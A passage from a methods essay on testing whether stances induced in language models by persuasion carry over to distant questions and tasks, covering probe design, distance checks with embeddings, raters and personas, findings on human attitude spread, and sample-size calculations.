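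Han and colleagues then told the models to adopt a persona, which, like an induced stance, works only through the context. They tested how well a model's answers predicted whether it had the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 50, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by about 1.03. Some wordings of the persona had a larger effect on sycophancy, but it was never close to the effect on self-reports. A persona with strong self-control likewise raised self-rated self-control but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

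The personas stayed in the context during the tasks, so forgetting can't explain the weak results. But the questionnaire was much closer to the persona than the dilemma task was. A model that has just read that it is agreeable only has to repeat this on a questionnaire about agreeableness. Agreeableness is only weakly linked to the dilemma task, since an agreeable person can disagree politely about a moral question. Because the two probes differ in closeness to the persona as well as in the form of the answer, the results don't show how much of the gap comes from form.

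### Does asking for an opinion shape the later act?

Several of the same researchers took up this problem in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They point out that broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviour even in people, so they wrote questionnaires that followed the matching rule. A standard personality item reads "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while the matched item for the card game reads "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

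They tested 11 models on four tasks: the card game, the moral dilemmas, factual questions with confidence ratings (to measure honesty), and a word-association test of implicit bias. Each questionnaire was about a policy for the task. With the moral dilemmas, for example, one version was about relying on independent judgment and the other about deferring when uncertain. The instructions never told the model to act in line with its answers.

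When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, the matched questions predicted behaviour far better than the broad traits did. On the three tasks other than implicit bias, the best correlations for the broad traits were only 0.06 to 0.07. The researchers then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The table gives the correlation between endorsing a policy and following it.

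| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The relation mostly held for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. It did not change significantly for risk-taking. For implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more bias in both settings.

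The sycophancy relation disappeared mainly because the models' behaviour changed. Their questionnaire answers were fairly consistent between the two settings (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never gave way to the other opinion when the questionnaire was in the conversation, but did so 75% to 100% of the time without it.

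Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that "asked to evaluate a policy, models tend to adopt it". This is convincing for sycophancy, because they kept the other settings the same and the change in behaviour was very large. It is less clear whether the models followed their own answers or the policy described in the questions. A questionnaire that mentions independent judgment twelve times could act as an instruction even if the model didn't answer it.

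*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) offers a way to separate these. The experimenters ask a yes/no question, write the answer into the conversation as though the model had given it, and then ask a second question. They compare two conversations that are identical except that the written answer is "Yes" in one and "No" in the other, so any difference in the second answer must come from the first. They also record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of a single answer, which can reveal an effect too weak to change the model's choice.

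A stated view doesn't always shape later choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave each model its own ranking of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, before a set of moral dilemmas. The ranking did not reliably bring the models' choices into line with their stated values, and for Claude models it made the two agree less. The matching rule would predict both this result and that of Kocielnik and colleagues, because a list of 16 general values is a poor match for any particular dilemma, whereas their questionnaires described the task the model was about to do.

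Asking for opinions first in a persuasion study therefore risks creating the effect the study is meant to detect. Suppose a persuaded model rates a helmet law at 40 and then divides a road-safety budget. It may spend less on enforcement because of the argument about privacy, or because it has just said it dislikes helmet laws. In the second case, the persuasion still matters because it lowered the rating, but the stance might not have affected the budget without the rating question.

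### One probe for each copy of the conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate sessions for studies that try to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. That works for tendencies the model acquired in training, but an induced stance ends with the conversation that produced it. In a separate session, the persuaded and control groups would receive the same input, so the stance could not carry over.

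The experimenter can instead save the list of messages when the persuasion ends, make several copies, and add a different probe to each. Every copy contains the same argument and replies, but none contains another probe or its answer. The neutral-control conversations need the same treatment. For an agent, the experimenter must also restore the files, browser pages and anything else the agent has changed.

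The question that checks whether the persuasion worked also belongs in its own copy of the conversation. Otherwise it acts as an opinion probe that comes before all the others. The commitment routine that Jeong and colleagues used before their coding and web tasks had this drawback. Separate copies let the experimenter learn whether the conversation changed the model's stance without making the model state that stance before it acts.

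Copying has three other uses:

- If two copies get the same probe, any difference between their answers is chance. This measures ordinary variation with the full conversation in place.
- One copy can get the opinion probe and then the decision probe, while another gets only the decision. The average difference between these decisions, over many conversations, shows how much asking for an opinion shapes the act.
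- Because both forms of probe follow the same conversation, the experimenter can check whether the conversations that move opinions most also move decisions most. The totals of Geng and colleagues can't show this.

Copies of the same conversation are not independent. If 100 persuaded and 100 control conversations each have five copies, there are 1,000 answers but only 200 conversations. An unusually strong argument in one conversation affects all five of its copies, so the analysis should treat those five as a group. Otherwise, the confidence intervals will be too narrow.

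### Crossing the form with the distance

The earlier helmet rating and fire-safety budget differ in subject as well as in whether they ask for an opinion or a decision. To separate the two effects, the experimenter needs to ask for both an opinion and a decision on the same subject, first for a subject close to the induced stance and then for a distant one.

| | Opinion probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
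| **Near: platform liability** | Rate a law that makes platforms liable for users' posts | Advise a legislator to vote for or against that law |
| **Far: motorcycle helmets** | Rate a law that requires helmets | Split a budget between enforcing the law and giving riders voluntary advice |

Ratings, votes and budget shares have different units, but dividing each carryover by the standard deviation of the control runs puts them on a common scale. Suppose carryover is then 0.8 for the near opinion and 0.2 for the far decision. With only these two probes, the drop of 0.6 could come from the subject, the form or both. If the far opinion gives 0.6 and the near decision gives 0.4, changing the subject lowers carryover by 0.2 with either form, and changing the form lowers it by 0.4 at either distance. Most of the drop in this example therefore comes from the change of form.

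### The case for each form

Opinion probes are better at finding small effects. A rating can fall from 70 to 58, whereas a yes/no decision may stay the same unless support falls below some threshold. The link from stance to answer is also easier to state, because fewer other considerations affect a rating than a decision. Sometimes the opinion is itself the outcome that matters, as when someone asks an assistant what it thinks of a proposed law.

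Priming can move opinions, which weakens them as a probe, and an opinion question makes it fairly obvious which answer would be consistent with an earlier one. The persona results suggest that a model can also describe itself differently while its behaviour stays much the same.

Decision probes come closer to testing the usual worry, that a persuaded assistant will act differently. They can also hide the link to the stance better, since the model can write a budget without being asked what it thinks of mandates. But a decision also depends on the duties of the role, the rules of the task and the model's safety training. If these already settle the answer, as they probably did for the traveller without documents, the probe can't detect even a strong stance.

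The question "What would you decide?" is still close to an opinion probe, because the model only describes a choice that has no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which 20 models chose between tasks, such as a shorter and a longer version of the same job, and each then had to do the one it picked. A persuasion study could similarly let the model choose between writing a tool that blocks online tracking for everyone and writing a guide that helps users make their own choices, then have it write the one it picked.

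Whether a probe asks for an opinion or a decision, the results depend on which answers it allows. Mahajan and colleagues compared the values that 24 models stated with the values they favoured in moral dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both, the correlation for one Llama model was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the questions about values, apparently because only the Llama model's firmer preferences still counted. When the models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlations for many of them fell to around zero or below, because they so often declined to choose.

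An experimenter could make a model's opinions and decisions seem to agree or disagree by adding an option such as "depends" to only one of the questions. It is safer for a persuasion study to offer matching options in both questions and report how often the model chose "depends" in each group. If a model moves from supporting helmet laws to "depends" after being persuaded against them, its answer has changed in the predicted direction, but an analysis that drops neutral answers would miss this change.

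## How can the distance between topic and probe be checked in advance?

The experimenter has to show that each probe's subject is far from the persuasion topic and that the stance still bears on it. The experimenter needs to make both judgements before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to call a probe "distant" if the model's answers shifted and "too distant" if they didn't. Software can easily check how far the subject is from the topic, but checking whether the stance bears on it takes people or a trial run of the model.

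### Sentence embeddings

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only direction matters. The score is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

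Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose a claim about privacy has the embedding (2, 1, 0), a question about platform liability has (1, 2, 0), and a question about helmets has (0, 1, 2). Each vector has length √5. The cosine similarity between the claim and the liability question is (2 + 2 + 0)/5 = 0.8, and between the claim and the helmet question it is (0 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.2.

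Jeong and colleagues used the embedding model SBERT to check that their coding and web research tasks were unrelated to the persuasive claims. The average similarity was 0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.067. For comparison, they scored the claims against five task prompts related to them, openly or by implication. Those pairs averaged only 0.110, with a standard deviation of 0.110.

So 0.023 is low, but related pairs score low too. Dividing the difference between the two averages by a typical standard deviation shows how well the score separates the groups:

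$$d = \frac{0.110 - 0.023}{\sqrt{(0.067^2 + 0.110^2)/2}} \approx \frac{0.087}{0.091} \approx 0.96$$

The average scores for related and unrelated pairs are about one standard deviation apart, so the two sets overlap a lot. Suppose an experimenter accepts any probe that scores below the midpoint, 0.067. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, about 35% of related pairs would pass, and about 26% of unrelated pairs would fail. In a pool with equal numbers of each, nearly a third of the accepted probes would be related to the claim.

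The real scores may not be normally distributed. The related group mixes open relations with implied ones, and the implied ones probably account for many of the low scores. This is a problem because a far probe should have an implied relation. For example, one web task was to find ways to help a friend quit smoking, which shares hardly any words with the claim that individuals must take responsibility for online privacy. But someone who thinks people should look after themselves might recommend willpower over a support programme. The stance doesn't predict the number of searches, which the experiment counted, but it might help predict the advice. An embedding of the task prompt can't distinguish between scoring the task by the number of searches and scoring it by the advice.

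Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to direction. One claim in the experiment was that platforms should be liable for harmful posts, and the opposing claim was that they should not. The two differ by one word, so any probe will probably be about equally far from both, although the two stances predict opposite answers. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) describes this difficulty in searching for arguments that take a particular side on a claim. The main challenge is to separate them from arguments for the other side, because both share much of the claim's wording. The sign *s* in the carryover formula therefore has to come from a source other than cosine similarity.

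Embeddings are still useful for rejecting probes that are too close to the topic. The experimenter should measure each probe's similarity to everything in the conversation, including the model's own replies, and look at the highest score, because one pair could score 0.3 even if the whole set averages 0.023.

### Ratings by people

People can judge similarities that don't depend on wording. *Creation of stimulus sets for studying lateral attitude change* (Boege, Linne and colleagues, 2020) describes materials for experiments on whether a change in one attitude spreads to related ones. The researchers pilot-tested 145 potential attitude objects with 281 participants across three studies. The first study used drawings of dinosaurs, and the second used photographs of objects such as household articles and sports equipment. In the third, participants rated social and political issues for how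 positive, important and similar they were, and the researchers also measured whether participants were aware of the similarity.

*Lateral Attitude Change* (Bohner, Linne and colleagues, 2020) describes pilot studies that used two measures of how related political issues are. For the first, participants rated each issue on four scales, and the researchers used the ratings to place the issues on a map, with similarly rated issues close together. For the second, participants estimated how likely it was that someone who had changed their mind about one issue would also change it about another. An earlier study had asked people whether they would change their *own* minds, but the researchers reworded the question because people might answer it to look good.

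The second question is close to a link check, but the first is only a rough subject check, since two issues can get similar ratings without sharing a subject. The researchers looked for issues that were close on the map but that people thought unlikely to change together, and found none. Quotas for women in senior management were close to an unconditional basic income on both measures. Online supermarkets and a longer primary school were moderately close on both. Teaching children with mental disabilities in ordinary schools came nearest to what the researchers wanted, but people still gave it a moderate chance of changing with basic income.

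High ratings didn't guarantee a shift either. In the main experiment, with 180 students, arguments against a basic income lowered support for it by more than 30 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The other four attitudes, including the one towards quotas, didn't change significantly. Each group had only about 60 students, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

A second report with the same main title, by Bohner, Elleringmann and colleagues (2020), used pictures of space aliens whose resemblance the researchers could adjust. In a pilot, 46 people rated the aliens' similarity from 1 to 9. One set of three aliens scored 6.72, 5.87 and 4.37 for similarity to the alien that the experiment would make more or less likeable. In the experiment, with 201 women, attitudes spread to the similar aliens, but higher similarity ratings did not predict a stronger effect. However, the ratings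 covered a fairly narrow range, and very dissimilar aliens might have given a different result.

An experimenter can use the same two questions to check probes, asking raters how different the two subjects are and whether views on them are related. Using a separate group of raters for each question is better, because someone who has just said that privacy and helmets are very different subjects may feel obliged to say that views on them are unrelated. However, the ratings only measure what people would connect, and a model may connect other things.

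### Which attitudes go together

A *belief network* uses data on people's opinions instead of their judgements about which attitudes are linked. Each attitude is a point, and a line joins two attitudes if one helps to predict the other. The stronger the prediction, the closer the points. Attitudes to helmets and privacy could be close together in the network even though the subjects have little in common.

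Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, tested whether these distances predict how attitude change spreads. After three pilot studies with 2,788 people in total, they ran two experiments with 3,004 and 2,999 Americans. In the first wave of each experiment, they measured attitudes and estimated the network. Then, before collecting the results, they preregistered their predictions of which attitudes would change and by how much.

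In the second wave, they randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of two groups whose attitudes they tried to change. One of these groups received material about banking in both experiments. The other received material about terrorism in the first experiment and crime in the second. The targeted attitudes changed, and so did others. Attitudes closer to the target in the network typically changed more, and these changes generally accompanied change in the target.

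This is better evidence than a similarity rating, because the predictions came first and could have been wrong. But it doesn't show that change spreads along every link in a network. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) explain that the political scientist Philip Converse used *static constraint* to mean how well you can predict a person's other views from one you already know. *Dynamic constraint* means that changing one view changes another. In survey experiments with members of the public and political elites, Coppock and Green found that a change in one attitude need not change related attitudes, even among people whose views fit together well.

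*Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* treats both studies as evidence that dynamic constraint is weak. One explanation it discusses is that people update the belief that new information brings to mind but rarely think of more distant beliefs unless prompted. The two studies are compatible if change spreads in the pattern the network predicts, but only weakly. If so, the network is more useful for ranking candidate probes than for predicting that any of them will show an effect.

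### Testing the link on the model

The same idea works for a language model, without any persuasion. The experimenter gives the model many different personas, measures each persona's stance on privacy and its answer to the probe, and checks whether the stance predicts the answer.

The two questions should go in separate conversations with the same persona, because otherwise the model may answer the second to fit the first. Separate conversations don't work for repeated runs without personas. If the prompt is identical each time, the model's stance in one conversation and its probe answer in another vary independently. The stance and the probe then have to share a conversation, and any correlation will include the effect of having just stated an opinion.

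Suppose that 200 personas rate the claim about individual responsibility and a helmet law, and the correlation is −0.30. The 95% interval runs from about −0.42 to −0.17, so personas that favour individual responsibility tend to like helmet laws less, as the link predicts. The correlation can also be used to estimate roughly how large a shift to expect. If persuasion moved the stance by one standard deviation, and the correlation were entirely due to the stance's effect on helmet ratings, those ratings would fall by 0.3 standard deviations, or 6 points if their standard deviation is 20.

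The real effect could be much smaller, because a libertarian persona will probably dislike both privacy mandates and helmet laws because of its politics, and an argument about privacy won't change that. A model may also play a libertarian more consistently than real libertarians behave. Comparing only personas with the same general politics would reduce this problem, but would leave less variation in the stance. Some personas may also give everything high ratings, which would make any two ratings rise and fall together. A question with no link, such as how popular full-face helmets are, would reveal that.

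Another option is to randomly assign the stance written into the persona. *Beyond Demographics* (2024) tried something similar with model agents, each paired with a real person. Giving an agent its partner's opinion on one topic brought their opinions significantly closer on topics nearby in a belief network built from human data, but giving it the partner's demographic details did not. The network had only 18 topics in two very distinct clusters, so "nearby" mostly meant in the same cluster. The result is therefore little evidence about finer distances.

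Random assignment solves the problem of the libertarian, because the personas then differ only in the one opinion. It can't rule out that the model is following the persona description as an instruction. A probe that fails even this test is unlikely to respond to persuasion, so the test is most useful for eliminating probes.

### Raters who predict the direction

The experimenter usually invents the probe and its link to the stance together, which makes the link seem more obvious than it is. A simple remedy is to show raters the stance, the argument and the probe, and ask whether someone persuaded by the argument would give a higher, lower or unchanged answer. Raters need to see the argument because the link can depend on it. They should not know the experimenter's prediction or any results.

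Some of the probes shown to raters should have no link to the topic, so that "the same" is sometimes the right answer. Raters who find a reason why the stance would change a list-sorting task are probably looking too hard for a link.

If 20 raters chose among the three answers at random, 12 or more would pick the predicted one only about 1.3% of the time. Beating chance isn't enough, though, because if 12 raters say "lower" and 8 say "higher", the model may be just as divided, as it could be over platform liability. A stricter rule, such as 15 of 20 in the predicted direction and no more than two in the opposite one, would exclude such probes. Asking raters for a one-sentence reason also shows whether they agree for the reason the experimenter had in mind.

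Raters can also mark probes that are too close to the topic. The experimenter should remove these before seeing any results, much as Liu and colleagues used a stricter set of 35 questions alongside their full 64. The timing matters because removing even one probe can change the result. Suppose ten probes have an average carryover of 5 points, and one of them has a carryover of −15. Removing that probe raises the average to 7.2. If the experimenter decides only after seeing the results that it was "really about privacy", readers can't tell whether the exclusion was justified.

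### Guessing the conversation from the answer

The checks so far examine the probe or the link. A judge can also examine the answers and try to guess which conversation came before each one. If the judge can tell, the conversation affected the answers.

Holtzman and West used a test of this kind in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026). They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked it to write something. The same model then read two texts written with different secrets and picked the one whose secret was a given word, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They used 15 words, which make 105 pairs, and tested each pair in both orders and with each word as the target, for 420 trials per model.

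The two orders matter because some models pick one position more often. Given the stories in only one order, DeepSeek V3.2 picked the first story 76% of the time. With both orders, a judge that always picks the first story scores exactly 50%.

The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for three kinds of writing.

| Model | Short stories | Five-paragraph essays | Short jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
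| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 71.4 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 53.3 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 49.5 | 50.0 |

None of the stories contained the secret word, but when the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A search for shared words would have missed the connection between the story and the secret word.

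GPT-5.4's score of 41.9% is below chance, and Holtzman and West treat that as a trace too, since a judge who is reliably wrong is still responding to something. The effect was clearer when they told models to avoid anything associated with the word. GPT-5.4's accuracy then fell to 8.8%, apparently because the models wrote conspicuously about other things. The 41.9% is less convincing because the 420 trials reuse the same 15 stories, so one odd story affects many trials. GPT-5.4 was right every time when the target was "entropy" and never when it was "bracket".

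These figures may understate leakage in a persuasion study, where nobody tells the model to keep the conversation out of its answer. Without the instruction to keep the secret, four of the five models in the table reached 97% to 100% accuracy on stories. Placing the secret in the user's message, where a persuader's argument would normally appear, also raised accuracy for all five, to 93.6% for DeepSeek. But the secret word is almost the only content in a very short prompt, and Holtzman and West suggest that a longer, richer prompt might mask it.

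For a persuasion study, a judge should try to guess the topic of the earlier conversation from the model's answer to the probe, using conversations that contain no persuasion. In a pilot, the model reads a neutral description of online tracking in some runs and of ocean tides in others, then explains its view of a helmet law. The judge reads one answer of each kind, in both orders, and picks the one that followed the description of tracking. If the judge succeeds, the subject affects the model's answers to the probe even when there is no stance to transfer. With persuasive conversations about privacy, a correct guess could instead mean that the model's stance had transferred to the helmet law, which is the effect the study is looking for.

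A weak judge can miss leakage in a probe. Opus identified the secrets in DeepSeek's stories 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for DeepSeek itself. On Sonnet's stories, Sonnet scored 70.5% and DeepSeek 56.7%. A small pilot can also miss leakage, because a score of 50% on 100 independent pairs has a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. Narrowing that interval to between 45% and 55% takes 400 pairs.

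A probe can also pass because its answers hardly vary. The short jokes revealed nothing about the secrets, but Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15. Answers that fixed would not show a stance either.

### Combining the checks

A probe needs to pass a subject check and a link check, and a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other. The experimenter can carry them out in this order, from cheap to expensive:

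1. Write down the stance, the argument, the probe, how to score it and the predicted direction. Set the pass marks for everything below.
2. Compare the probe with the full conversation using embeddings, and reject it if the highest score is in the range of known near probes.
3. Have one group of people rate how similar the subjects are, and another group predict the direction of the shift.
4. Measure the correlation between stance and probe across personas, and run the topic-guessing pilot with neutral conversations.

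The table applies this to two of the earlier probes for the stance that individuals should be responsible for their own online privacy. All the results are invented.

| Check | Pass mark | Platform liability law | Motorcycle helmet law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject: highest cosine similarity | Below 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Subject: similarity rating, 1 to 9 | 3 or less | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| Subject: correct topic guesses, 400 pairs | 95% interval entirely below 60% | 68% | 52% |
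| Link: 20 raters (lower / same / higher) | At least 15 lower, at most 2 higher | 9 / 4 / 7 | 15 / 4 / 1 |
| Link: correlation across 200 personas | 95% interval entirely below 0 | −0.12 | −0.30 |

The liability law fails every check. Its subject is too close to privacy, and the raters disagree about which way the answer should move. The correlation has the predicted sign, but its interval, about −0.25 to 0.02, includes zero.

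The helmet law passes, with an interval of about 47% to 57% for the topic guesses. Its cosine similarity is close to 0.110, the average for Jeong and colleagues' related pairs, but this is no reason to reject it, because the law is supposed to be related to the stance. If the raters had predicted a shift but the personas had shown no correlation, people would recognise a link that the model didn't seem to use. It would then be better to look for another probe than to run the experiment and interpret an unchanged rating as a failure of transfer.

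## How much sensitivity does distance cost, and how can it be recovered?

A probe can pass every check for distance and link and still show no effect, because only part of a shift in the stance is likely to reach a distant subject. *Sensitivity* is the chance that a probe detects stance transfer of a given size that exists, and it drops quickly as the expected shift gets smaller. Nobody yet knows how large a shift to expect in language models, but measurements of how changed attitudes spread in people are a reason to expect a small one.

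### How far do changed attitudes spread in people?

Coppock and Green had people read one of four newspaper opinion pieces and then asked them about the topics of all four. A control group read none. The pieces argued for paying for transport through user fees, a flat income tax, private insurance for veterans, and less regulation of Wall Street. All of them criticised government waste or interference, so a reader persuaded by one had a reason to apply the same criticism to the other three topics, which therefore served as far probes.

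The experiment included two online samples of the public and an "elite" sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and finance workers. The table gives the average shifts, measured in standard deviations, and the shift on the other topics as a percentage of the direct shift.

| Sample | People | Topic of the piece | Other topics | Other topics as % of direct (95% interval) |
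|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.8% (−8.1 to 8.7) |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 6.4% (−25.7 to 26.2) |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.245 | −0.02 | −9.4% (−24 to 5) |
| All three | 7,706 | – | – | 1.4% (−8 to 6) |

Follow-up interviews 10 days and a month later found no delayed spread either.

However, the links between topics may have been weak to begin with. Answers on different topics had an average correlation of only 0.06 in the Mechanical Turk sample and 0.00 in the Lucid sample. If attitudes spread in proportion to these correlations, the shift on other topics should have been about 6% of the direct shift in the Mechanical Turk sample and zero in the Lucid sample. Both values fall within the intervals. Among the elites, the correlation was 0.22, and the interval is wide enough to include 22%.

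In a second experiment, Coppock and Green used more closely related questions, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. They asked whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For half the sample, the question specified employers with deeply held religious convictions, which raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. The added words had almost no effect on four later questions, such as whether officials with religious objections could refuse marriage licences to same-sex couples. Across the experiment and its replication, only one of eight estimates was significant, and it was in the wrong direction. But the added words made the first question narrower, so people may have answered a different question without changing their minds.

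People became more consistent when someone pointed out a contradiction. Some participants said they wanted a smaller government but more spending on education. After being reminded of this, they favoured less spending in five other areas, by about 0.15 to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### When only the related attitude changes

Psychologists call the spread of a changed attitude to related objects *lateral attitude change*. A 2015 theory distinguishes generalisation, in which the targeted attitude changes and related attitudes change with it, from displacement, in which only the related attitudes change. Bohner and colleagues describe the experiment that inspired much of this work, in which a minority of the participants' own group argued for stricter gun control. Participants kept their view on guns but changed their view on whether gay men should serve in the US military. The proposed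 explanation is that people take in a minority's arguments but don't want to be seen to side with it.

If models did this, dropping every run in which the stance hadn't moved would discard the evidence. It is better to give the probe in every run and report the runs together.

Displacement has been hard to reproduce. In their basic-income experiment, Bohner and colleagues told some students that the arguments came from a minority of 20%, and others that they came from a majority of 80%. Both groups changed their view by about the same amount, so neither had rejected the message and displacement couldn't be tested. *Lateral attitude change: Stalking the elusive displacement effect* (Linne, Glaser and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in which 471 people read positive and negative ratings of products. Changed attitudes generalised to other products, and more strongly to similar ones.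 Telling people not to trust the ratings weakened the generalisation but didn't produce displacement.

Bohner and colleagues point out that generalisation mostly appears between close objects. Other researchers found generalisation between recycling and climate change, but not between gun control and climate change. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found the same pattern in their belief networks.

### Does it help to point out the link?

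If people rarely think of distant beliefs unprompted, a prompt should help. Turgut Keskintürk tested this in an experiment with 2,414 Americans in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*. Four groups saw information about either income inequality or social mobility, and some of these also read that experts think the two topics may be linked. A fifth group served as the control.

*Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, the working paper that followed, reports that the information produced large changes in beliefs about its own topic. Beliefs about the other topic didn't change significantly, with or without the extra sentence. With the sentence, the estimates were in the expected direction but too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The sentence was also a weak cue, since it stated that the topics were connected but not what a reader should conclude.

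Keskintürk adds that most researchers who look for this kind of spread don't publish their null results. If that is right, attitudes spread less far than the published results suggest.

### Why people are an uncertain guide to models

Persuasion can have a much larger direct effect on a model than on people. Geng and colleagues could change most of GPT-5's opinions, whereas the opinion pieces moved people by less than half a standard deviation. If the same fraction of the shift carries over to an unrelated task, it is easier to detect when the direct shift is larger.

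A model also doesn't have to remember the argument. That should make it easier to apply the argument to a new subject, but it also makes priming easier, so models could show more carryover than people even if their stances don't transfer more.

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh et al., 2026) found this kind of spread in Llama-3.1-8B. The model played 3,309 characters with profiles from a US survey. Over 30 turns, a second model tried to make one of each character's important beliefs more extreme. A related belief moved with it on all six measures, including how much money the character would give to the cause. An unimportant belief, such as mountains being more inspiring than beaches, stayed fairly stable.

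But the related beliefs were near probes, often close to paraphrases. For example, the belief that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being was paired with the belief that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness. Seckin and colleagues also report the comparison only for conversations in which the second model was pushing the belief. The result is evidence that persuasion spreads to closely related beliefs in a small model, but it provides little evidence about whether an argument about privacy would change a model's answers about helmets.

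### How many runs does a far probe need?

A rough forecast multiplies the shift in the stance by the strength of the link:

$$\text{expected far shift} = \text{direct shift} \times \text{link strength}$$

Link strength here means how far the probe moves for each point the stance moves. Suppose persuasion raises the share of runs that choose individual responsibility for privacy by 40 percentage points, and the link to a yes/no question about a helmet law has strength 0.15. The share of runs that oppose the law should then rise by 40 × 0.15 = 6 points.

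The usual planning target is an 80% chance of detecting the shift with a two-sided test at the 5% level. That requires the true shift to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80%. A yes/no answer near 50% has a variance of 0.25, so the difference between two groups of *n* runs has a variance of 0.5/*n*. Solving for *n*, with the shift *d* as a proportion, gives

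$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.5}{d^2} = \frac{3.92}{d^2}$$

| Link strength | Expected shift after a direct shift of 40 points | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 30 points | 44 |
| 0.30 | 12 points | 272 |
| 0.15 | 6 points | 1,089 |
| 0.125 | 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 2 points | 9,800 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. If links in models were as weak as Coppock and Green's pooled estimate of 1.4%, the expected shift would be 0.56 points, and detecting it would take 125,000 runs per group. An experiment with 100 runs per group, which is plenty for a near probe, would almost certainly miss it.

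Ratings often need fewer runs than counts of how often the answer changes. With a standard deviation of 20, detecting a 6-point shift on a 0–100 scale takes about 174 runs per group. But a 6-point shift in a rating isn't equivalent to the answer changing in 6 more runs out of 100, so the experimenter should forecast the shift separately for each kind of answer. Long agent tasks usually need more runs than either, because times and search counts vary so much from run to run.

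### Why more runs of one probe do not replace more probes

Running the helmet question 1,089 times per group can show that the argument affects answers about helmets, but not that it affects far probes in general, because helmets may be an unusual case. Answers to the same probe partly repeat one another, so another helmet answer adds less evidence for the broader claim than an answer to a new probe would.

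The *design effect*, a standard correction from survey research, measures the cost:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of answers to each probe, and ρ measures how much more alike two answers to the same probe are than answers to different probes, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). Suppose a study runs each of 20 probes 50 times per group, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,000 answers per group contain about as much information as 93 answers to 93 different probes. The smallest shift the study can reliably detect is then 20.6 points, up from 6.3 if all 1,000 answers were independent. More repeats would hardly help, because with this ρ a probe never counts for more than 1/0.2 = 5 independent answers.

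Published evaluations can be more lopsided than this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes 5,200 judged answers that came from only eight distinct prompts, and therefore uses the prompt rather than the answer as the unit of analysis.

Rewording a probe doesn't make it a new one. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) compared tests of 100 mathematics problems. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across tests when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. For variants of one template ρ was 0.74, but for programming tasks from the same software project it was typically only about 0.03. Because ρ varies this much, an experimenter should estimate it in a pilot rather than guess. Ordinary 95% intervals for the mathematics tests contained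 the true score as little as 54% of the time, but when Qiu used a pilot to widen them, they contained it at least 93% of the time.

### Comparing each probe with itself

The figure of 10.8 applies when the two groups answer different probes, or when the analysis ignores which probe each answer belongs to. A persuasion study can do better by giving both groups the same probes, calculating carryover for each probe, and averaging the results. If one law is more popular than another, that difference cancels, and the remaining variation is in how much persuasion affects the answers to each probe.

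Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of pairing for comparing two models on the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free". Ignoring groups of related questions can make the standard error too small. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

The next table continues the example, with 1,000 answers per group divided in different ways. We assume the effect of persuasion has a standard deviation of 8 points across probes.

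| Probes | Runs of each probe per group | Standard error | Smallest shift detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8.2 points | 23 points |
| 20 | 50 | 2.7 points | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.2 points | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 points | 5.6 points |

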